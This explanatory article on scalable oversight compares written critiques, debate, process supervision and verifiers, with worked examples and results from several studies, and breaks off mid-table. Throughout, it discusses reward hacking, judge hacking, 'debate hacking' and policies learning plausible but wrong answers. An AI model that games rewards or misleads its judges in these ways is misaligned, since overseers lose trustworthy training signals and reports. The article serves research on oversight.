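# Combining written critiques with debate, process supervision and verifiers in AI training

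## Four kinds of supervision and what each one returns

A model-written critique is a natural-language comment in which one AI model points out a flaw in another's output. Researchers study critiques as a way to supervise large language models on work that people find hard to check. They often combine critiques with debate, in which models argue before a judge; process supervision, which gives feedback on the individual steps of a solution; and verifiers, which accept, reject or score an answer. How these methods can work together depends on what each one takes in and returns.

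### When the supervisor cannot check the work

Training by feedback works only if somebody can tell good output from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model learns them by imitation. They can only judge others. For example, someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognize one. On harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. Feedback then becomes misleading, because a polished answer with a hidden flaw may score above a plain correct one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that under careless evaluation a model might learn to exploit the evaluator's biases by giving answers that look good but are systematically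 wrong.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system on tasks that its supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the term mainly for objectives that are too expensive to evaluate often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers but set aside mobile phones, and that cannot ask the people in the office about every object it finds. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. This version of the problem is harder because paying for more checks does not provide a checker who understands the work. The supervisor can also be another model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,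 consider it natural for developers to train a new model against the judgements of its predecessor, which makes the judge the weaker party by design.

### Finding a flaw and checking one

One remedy is to give the supervisor an assistant. Saunders and colleagues say this assumes that the assistance is simpler to evaluate than the original task. In their example of bugs in code, finding a bug means searching a whole program without knowing where to look or whether there is a bug at all. But a supervisor who is told that line 212 divides by zero when the list is empty only has to read that line and try an empty list.

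Irving and colleagues put a related idea in the terms of complexity theory. Let $H$ be the judge, here a fast algorithm that answers yes or no. Alone, it can settle only the questions it can compute itself, $H(q)$. If a strong model supplies an answer $x$, the judge has only to check it, and the questions within reach become those for which $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ holds. Add a critic with an objection $y$, and the formula becomes

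$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

In words, there is an answer $x$ that the judge still accepts after hearing any possible objection $y$. Each further reply adds a quantifier. If the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The result assumes that players always find the best move, which training does not guarantee, and people are less dependable judges than $H$.

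The assumption can fail because an objection may itself be too hard to judge. Irving and colleagues remark that flaws can have flaws of their own. One good objection is also enough to reject an answer, whereas accepting an answer means inferring that no good objection exists because the critic didn't produce one. That inference is only as reliable as the critic. There is evidence that critiques help human evaluators, but whether checking an objection is easier than finding one is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

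### One wrong answer, four returns

Suppose the policy, the model in training, is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. It writes a solution in three steps: (1) 50 are divisible by 2, (2) 33 are divisible by 3, and (3) the answer is therefore 50 + 33 = 83. The first two steps are correct, but the third counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the right answer is 83 − 16 = 67.

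A critique maps a question and an answer to a text, which Saunders and colleagues write as $Q, A \to C$. The model that writes it is called the critic. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a network that estimates future reward.) A good critique of the answer 83 would point out that 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3, so the sum counts it twice, as it does every other multiple of 6. Dividing 6 by 2 and by 3 confirms this. A critique is text without a grade, and its existence is no evidence against an answer, because a critic can object to anything. Saunders and colleagues made their model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. An objection is a spurious critique if the flaw it alleges doesn't exist or doesn't matter. For example, a critic might object to the correct solution, 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, on the grounds that 100 divided by 6 is 16.67, which rounds to 17. This sounds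 careful but is false, because the seventeenth multiple of 6 is 102, which is over 100.

A debate takes a question and an answer and returns a transcript and a verdict. In the original zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. A proposer-critic debate gives the players unequal parts. The policy acts as proposer and gives an answer, a critic attacks it, the proposer may reply, and a human or model judge rules on the answer. If the answer is 83, the critic would point out that 6 was counted twice. The proposer, whose reward depends on winning, might reply that the question asks for numbers divisible by 2 *or* 3, so both groups count in full. The judge then only has to decide whether a single number may add two to the total, and a competent judge rules against 83.

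A debate transcript can stay short because each statement answers the one before it, so the players follow a single line through all the arguments that somebody could raise. This depends on a critic who can say where the reasoning fails. No critic can do that with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that people know or suspect is wrong although no one can say which step fails. To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, a baseline in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it.

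Process supervision returns a score for each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The solution that ends in 83 would get two positives and a negative. A process reward model learns from such labels to score steps. Lightman and colleagues multiply its step probabilities to score the whole solution, so one bad step is enough to make the total low. With invented values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, the solution would score about 0.05. Outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final answer only, would mark the same solution as wrong without locating the mistake. Step scores locate the mistake but don't explain it, so a critique of the third step would add the explanation about multiples of 6.

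A verifier returns pass, fail or a score. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, treats it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a whole number between 0 and some maximum. An external verifier is a program, such as a set of tests that runs submitted code or a checker for formal proofs. For the counting problem, it can be a single line of code that compares 83 with the stored answer, 67, and returns 0. A learned verifier is a trained model that estimates whether an answer is correct, and for 83 it might return 0.1. The categories overlap here. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) notes that reward models are also called verifiers. A process reward model is in effect a learned verifier that works one step at a time.

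### From a return to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs numbers. The policy receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, each response earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. A verifier's output can serve as the reward directly. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which a verification function takes the place of a learned reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give it an objective that, in simpler notation, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

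$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such responses. The verifier's reward $v(x,y)$ is a fixed positive amount for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_0$, normally the policy before this stage of training.

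The same procedure can also use step scores. The policy then receives a reward at the end of each step rather than only at the end of the response, which makes it easier to tell which part of a solution deserved credit. But because the step rewards are added together, sound steps can make up for a false one. Pan and colleagues list this weakness as one cause of reward hacking.

A debate verdict must be converted into a number before it can serve as a reward. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, a model judge votes eight times on each exchange, and each player's reward is its share of the votes, so if six go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. When a model judge sets the reward, the training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), whether or not the judge hears a debate. A critique alone doesn't provide a number, so a judge reads it alongside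 the answer and then scores the answer to set the policy's reward. When developers train the critic, the judge can score the critique as well.

Any of these signals can contain errors, and a policy that happens to exploit one gains reward by doing so again. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting such errors instead of doing the task. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none. A language model might write code that passes weak tests and does little else. Exploiting a judge's errors is called judge hacking, and both critics and proposers can do it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the lack of a learned reward model to exploit as an advantage of RLVR. The only failure it lists for RLVR is an incorrect solution that passes verification.

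### A right answer by an unjustified step

One such solution to the counting problem starts with the 50 even integers and adds a third of the 50 odd ones, rounded up to 17, for a total of 67. The answer is right, but the solution doesn't justify rounding 16.67 up instead of down. Rounding up happens to work here because the odd multiples of 3 run 3, 9, 15 and so on to 99, just below the limit of 100. For the integers from 1 to 98, the same method gives 49 + 17 = 66, but the true count is 65.

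An answer check compares 67 with 67 and accepts the solution. Under RLVR the solution earns the full reward, so training makes the rounding rule more likely to appear again. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading gets such cases wrong. Uesato and colleagues measure them with the trace error rate, which is the share of problems with a correct final answer in which the reasoning contains at least one incorrect step. They track this because anyone with an answer key can discard reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to filter out. Pan and colleagues list correct answers with incorrect intermediate logic among the common forms of reward hacking, but rate the hacking risk of rule-based rewards as low. These judgements are compatible if the first is about the reasoning and the second is about the final answer, which is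 difficult to fake.

Whether a step check would do better depends on the instructions. An annotator using the three labels of Lightman and colleagues would probably mark the rounding step as neutral or negative. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake, which they defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. An annotator who took this definition literally could accept the step, because there are 17 odd multiples of 3 and the solution does reach 67. Learned scorers also differ in what they measure. Some estimate whether the steps so far are correct, and others estimate how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. The second kind should give the rounding step a high score, because it leads straight to 67.

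A critic could name the gap and offer the integers up to 98 as a counterexample, which a reader can check in a minute. In a debate, the effect of that objection depends on what the judge has to decide. It would be decisive for a judge ruling on the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues have their judge rule only on the final answer, so the correct verdict would still go to the proposer even though the objection is true. By that standard, the flaw does not matter and the critique is spurious.

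Ground truth about individual steps is expensive to obtain because a human expert has to evaluate every step or a formal verifier has to check every inference, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes. Trained step scorers cost less to run, but *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as vulnerable to bias, poor calibration and reward hacking. It considers outcome rewards hard to hack only when the verifier is trustworthy.

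| Mechanism | What it supplies | What it needs | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A text that points out a flaw | A critic able to find the flaw and a reader able to check it | Flaws the critic does not mention; whether the answer is right overall |
| Debate | A transcript and a verdict | A capable opponent and a judge who can follow the exchange | Points that neither player raises; the judge's own errors |
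| Process supervision | A score for each step | Separable steps, and labels from experts, a formal checker or a trained model | The reason for a low score; errors of a trained scorer |
| Verifier | Pass, fail or a score | A reference answer, tests or a formal proof; training labels if it is a learned model | With an answer check, how the solution got there; with tests, every case they omit |

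## Showing critiques to the evaluator

The simplest way to use a critique is to show it to the judge along with the answer. Experiments with this setup usually don't train the answering model on the judge's verdicts. Its answers therefore haven't adapted to the judge's weaknesses, and researchers can measure the effect of the critique by itself.

### Flaws found and flaws left unsaid

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with a language model trained on six related tasks. These were answering a question, judging whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting an answer with or without a critique to guide it. Most of their work used questions that ask for a summary of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, a critique objects that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten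 summary mentions the game. They trained one model on all six tasks so that any information it used to answer questions would also be available for finding mistakes in the answers.

In the main experiment, labelers wrote down as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit, and they found about 50% more flaws. Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, because a labeler could accept a spurious critique. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the flaw. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The people who had planted the flaws also judged the labelers' other objections. They accepted 71% of those from assisted labelers and 73% of those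 from unassisted ones, so assistance increased the number of objections without much change in their quality. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though, and the task takes a person ten minutes at most, so assistance might work differently on answers that people cannot check.

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why in a critique. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by sampling two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In one, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to contain flaws. In the other, they had the model critique each answer, asked a person how severe the alleged flaws were, and chose the answer with the milder critique, counting invalid critiques as the mildest. If the ratings lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't articulate.

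On summaries, the ratings did pick better answers than the critiques, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Results were mixed on artificial tasks with known answers. Ratings did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension. Critiques have an advantage in this comparison because somebody checks them, so a model can raise an objection it has little confidence in without being penalized if the objection is invalid.

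A gap between a model's ratings and its critiques also doesn't prove that the model has noticed particular flaws and left them out. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor. This would make its ratings more accurate but wouldn't give it a flaw in the text to point to in a critique.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the method to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that reads a programming question and an answer and attaches comments to quoted pieces of the code. To get training examples with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review, then ranked several critiques of the altered code.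 The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters disagree more about a critique when they have no known bug to compare it with.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found problems in training data that an earlier annotator had rated flawless. When it raised a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave supposedly flawless answers a rating that low in only 6% of cases.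 The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem.

The critic also invented bugs. Its critiques contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than human critiques did, though fewer than those of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a particular bug rises with the number of claims in a critique, since a long list is more likely to include the real problem and also more likely to include a false one. They made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and selecting the one with the highest value of

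$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which miss fewer problems but make more spurious claims. Contractors who started from the critic's draft achieved a better trade-off between these two errors than the critic alone did at any value of $\lambda$. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

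Nobody knows which value of $\lambda$ is best for training. The ideal experiment would collect data and train a separate model at each setting, but McAleese and colleagues say this would cost too much. They assume that catching more bugs gives better training data, but note that a critic might also introduce consistent biases. Their code samples were short, and most of the bugs used to train the critic were inserted deliberately. They leave open when a critic would need its own critic.

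Later studies of automated code review also found false alarms. According to *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for review comments, current tools overwhelm developers with invalid alerts, mostly because the models lack context and don't know a project's conventions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject code that meets its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make them more critical of correct code.

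Repeated reviews catch more defects, because a model misses different ones on different runs. *SWR-Bench* therefore recommends merging several independent reviews into one. But a merged review can also collect the false alarms of every run, so *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a false-positive rate beside every detection rate when it pools repeated readings of the same code. Its detection rate rises by less with each added reading but shows no clear ceiling.

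### What the judge does with a flag

A false alarm does harm only if the judge believes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy writes 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and that a judge working alone endorses 50 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. A critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If these rates also hold among the answers the judge endorsed, the critic objects to 20 of the 25 wrong answers and 10 of the 50 right ones. The judge reconsiders only these 30 answers.

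Suppose a judge checks each flag and confirms 75% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It would withdraw its endorsement from 15 wrong answers and 2 right ones, and still endorse 10 wrong answers and 48 right ones. A judge that believes every flag would endorse 5 wrong answers and 40 right ones.

To compare such judges, researchers often use macro-F1. It builds on two quantities, which are computed once for the right answers and once for the wrong ones. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the answers of that kind that the judge identifies. F1 combines them:

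$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Working alone, the judge endorses 75 answers, including 50 of the 60 right ones, so its F1 on right answers is 0.74. It rejects the other 25, including 15 of the 40 wrong ones, so its F1 on wrong answers is only 0.46. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.60. A judge that endorses almost everything gets a low macro-F1 even when most answers are right, because it rejects few of the wrong ones.

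| Judge | Right answers endorsed (of 60) | Wrong answers endorsed (of 40) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 50 | 25 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Checks every flag | 48 | 10 | 78 | 0.77 |
| Believes every flag | 40 | 5 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Believes every flag, and the critic flags everything | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.29 |

With a good critic, the credulous judge scores almost as well as the careful one and endorses fewer wrong answers. If the critic instead flags everything, the credulous judge endorses nothing, while the careful judge would still endorse 40 right answers and about 6 wrong ones, provided it could tell true flags from false ones as well as before. An experiment with one fixed, competent critic may therefore provide little evidence of how carefully the judge checks.

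### Five pairings of debater and judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic helps a model judge that is weaker than the models it supervises. In their proposer-critic debates, the critic can agree with the proposer's answer, and both speak for two rounds. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic has no hidden evidence to reveal. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends an answer it chose.

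Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. A program can check both kinds of answer, so they could mark all the judges' verdicts. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same developer and scored the verdicts by macro-F1.

Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. When Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on code, the gain was 14.0 points, or 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. On ARC-AGI-2, the gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The other two pairings, both on code, showed no reliable change, with differences of 1.4 points for gpt-oss-20B judging gpt-oss-120B and −0.2 points for Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3.5-35B. These results don't rule out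 a small effect, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains above about 3 to 5 points.

In the pairings that improved, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong endorsements is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections because, as Elasky and colleagues argue, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed work is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

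Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong answers, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, depending on the format, and in only 16–31% with one. Judges in the pairings that gained did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic.

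Whether debate helps depends on how the critic compares with the judge. When a debater is better at checking answers than at producing them, its critiques add something to its answers, but that isn't enough for debate to help. The debater was better at checking in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues provide more direct evidence for this. They took the code transcripts from the large Qwen pairing and replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find for itself most of what the critic had supplied.

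The judge's instructions also affected the scores. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example before ruling. In some debates, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that an answer was right, but the judge overruled them with its own counterexample, which often contained an arithmetic error. Removing the skeptical instructions raised the consultancy score to 0.774 and the debate score to 0.847. Telling the judge to be skeptical can thus lead the judge itself to raise false alarms, much as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found with elaborate prompts.

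Rebuttals had a negligible effect. In the pairings that showed a gain, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful during training. A second consultant did not match the critic in the code pairings where they tried one, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain there.

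Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the data cannot separate their effects. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, and capability might have contributed in other ways.

### Mathematics and the copying judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an online post rewritten in June, adds three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for all eight pairings.

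| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
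| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues now count debate as helping in five of eight pairings, including gpt-oss on mathematics, where the score rises from 0.682 under consultancy to 0.746 under debate. But the same judge scores 0.750 when it sees the answer alone. Consultancy is a poor baseline on mathematics because the proposer's defense persuades judges to accept wrong answers, and most of debate's gain there comes from undoing that effect. For a developer deciding whether to add a critic, the relevant comparison is between the "answer only" and "answer and one critique" columns. One critique adds between 7 and 19 points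 in four pairings and changes the score by at most about 2 points in the rest.

The post also gives reason to doubt that judges check the critic's claims. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is probably "rubber stamping", even though they prompted it to verify the solution for itself. This is hard to reconcile with the transcript review, in which the same judge worked through the problem in almost all of its correct verdicts. The judge may write out a derivation and still reach the critic's conclusion. The critic also makes its mistakes on harder questions, which would lower the judge's recall even if the judge weren't copying the critic.

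Their paper contains another hint that judges copy the critic. In the pairings where the judge improved, judges who had seen the critic's output scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. A judge that adopted the critic's opinion without checking it would also score close to the critic, and with a good critic it would look as successful as the credulous judge in the 60/40 example. If the judges were copying, the critic's advantage over the judge explains most of the gain, and the evidence that checking is necessary is weaker than it appears in the paper.

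A reader of the post raised a different objection, that debate might look better only because it makes verdicts more balanced. Macro-F1 favors judges whose verdicts are evenly divided, and judges under consultancy endorse more answers. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the large Qwen pairing on code. If judges guessed at random but endorsed answers as often as the real judges did, macro-F1 would differ by only about 1 point between the two formats, whereas the measured difference was 14 points. Debate also improved plain accuracy, though by less: 7.6 points in that pairing, about 11 in each ARC-AGI-2 pairing, and 2.5 for the large Qwen models on mathematics.

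### Critics that must oppose and critics that may agree

The same reader remarked that a critic who is free to agree sounds more like part of a grading tool than a debate opponent. Earlier experiments had mostly required opposition. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned two debaters opposite answers, so one always had to defend a wrong answer. The study used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and four models of different strengths as judges.

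Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate usually beat it when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Both failures fit the conditions of Elasky and colleagues, since a judge as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them and a very weak judge may be unable to use what they say. One round of debate worked about as well as three, which agrees with the finding on rebuttals.

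In a variant called open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen, and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, a lone consultant argues for its own choice. Judges noticed wrong choices far more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they did somewhat worse when the choice was right, because the opponent attacked right answers too. This opponent is like the critic that flags everything in the 60/40 example. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that both debaters should be free to argue for the same answer, and the critic in the 2026 experiments has that freedom.

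Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* that cooperative critics detect errors better than competing ones. Their models decide whether a response written by GPT-4 or Llama 2 contains a mistake. When debaters tried to win, they engaged in what the researchers call debate hacking: they misread the task to manufacture evidence, made overconfident claims, and steered the discussion to side issues. The cooperative format, ColMAD, tells each model to add what the other has missed. Debaters must support their claims with quotations that can be checked against the text, name a way each claim might be wrong, and state how confident they are. The models debate only if they disagree at the start.

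Chen and colleagues also offer a proof. If two dishonest debaters defend opposite verdicts as persuasively as they can, an ideal judge should ignore the debate and rely on their initial answers, whereas cooperative debaters can only improve on those answers. The experiments are stronger evidence, because the proof compares the worst outcome of competition with the best outcome of cooperation and so partly assumes the advantage it is meant to explain.

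Over ten runs with each of four pairs of models, cooperation beat competition by 12 to 37 points on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly. In the 60/40 example, a critic that flags 32 wrong answers and 12 right ones scores 0.78, and a critic that flags everything scores 0.77. This doesn't explain cooperation's lead, because cooperation also had the higher F1 for all six pairs in a separate test. Part of the advantage comes from skipping the debate when the models already agree. Competitive debate improved when Chen and colleagues gave it the same rule, but it still scored lower than cooperation.

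Cooperation's advantage over a single model is much smaller. When the two debaters were about equally capable, cooperating scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better debater alone. GPT-4o mini and the weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4 together, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o mini scored alone. The judge in these experiments was the same model as one of the debaters, so they do not test whether cooperation helps a weak judge supervise stronger models. The debaters were also only prompted to cooperate, with no reward or penalty for ignoring the instruction.

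## Training the answering model against a critic

The debaters in these experiments were only prompted, so winning earned them no reward. In debate training, the judge's verdict determines the reward for both debaters. An objection can then change the answers the policy gives in future, as well as the verdict on the current one. The reward also teaches the critic to write whatever lowers the judge's opinion of an answer.

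### A game between answer and critique

Let $J(a,c)$ be the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for an answer $a$ after reading a critique $c$. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, describes the ideal result as the answer that survives the strongest critique:

$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

After seeing the answer, the critic chooses $c$ to make the score as low as possible, so the proposer has to pick an answer that still scores well under that $c$.

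The counting problem can illustrate this with invented scores. Without a critique, the judge gives a score of 0.8 to the wrong answer, 83, because its three steps are short and clear, and 0.7 to the correct answer, 67. A policy trained on these scores learns to answer 83. A critic's best attack on 83 is to point out the double counting, which lowers its score to 0.1. The best attack on 67 is the false claim about rounding 16.67 up to 17. The judge mostly rejects that claim and lowers the score only to 0.6, so 67 now scores higher than 83. But if the judge believed every confident attack, both scores might fall to 0.05, and the policy would have no reason to prefer either answer.

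In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the proposer and critic split the judge's eight votes, so if the proposer's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1 - r$. A critic that honestly confirms a correct answer therefore helps the proposer get a reward of 1 and receives 0 itself.

### From sampled answers to an update

One model plays both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each. For every problem, the training program randomly chooses whether to train the answer or the critique. If it chooses the answer, the model writes several independent solutions and then one critique of each. If it chooses the critique, the model writes one solution and several independent critiques of it. The judge votes on every exchange. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update, so about half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. Since the critiques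 being trained all address the same solution, none gets a higher reward just because its solution was easier to criticize.

A common way to turn such rewards into an update is to compare each response with the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Suppose four solutions to one problem receive 6, 6, 2 and 2 votes, each out of eight. Their rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average is 0.5. The first two have an advantage $A_i$ of +0.25, so the update makes solutions like them more likely. The other two have an advantage of −0.25, so solutions like them become less likely. The critiques form separate groups and go through the same calculation, with $1 - r$ as the reward. Training changes the policy's weights but not the judge's, so a slightly different critic reviews the next batch of answers.

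Both players reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning. A critique that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

### Debaters with assigned answers

Earlier training experiments gave the debaters less freedom. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned two copies of a Llama 3 model opposite answers to questions about a short story. The debaters could read the story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. At each turn the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and training favored the one that left the judge more confident in the model's assigned answer.

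Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters got better at winning, but they found no such trend for trained consultants. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters who won more often with the original judge also won more often with a different, untrained one (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). This suggests that having an opponent discourages tricks that work on only one judge.

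Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge reached 77% accuracy with debates and 75% when it read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Its verdicts were as accurate after one-round debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, as after two-round debates.

Because the debaters were assigned sides, training could improve their arguments but not their choice of answer. A developer who trains with debate wants a policy that answers better, including without an opponent.

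### Peak accuracy and what follows it

Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Every problem had a known answer, but only a comparison run with RLVR used the answers as a reward. The other runs trained the policy on the judge's verdicts and used the known answers to measure the effect.

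They scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the judge's recall $R$ and precision $P$ on right answers with those on wrong ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{(R_{\text{right}} + R_{\text{wrong}} - 1)\,(P_{\text{right}} + P_{\text{wrong}} - 1)}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If the judge does worse than chance, both brackets are negative and the score is given a minus sign. In the 60/40 example, the judge who works alone would score 0.24 and the judge who checks every flag 0.55. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the indicator of reward hacking.

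| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
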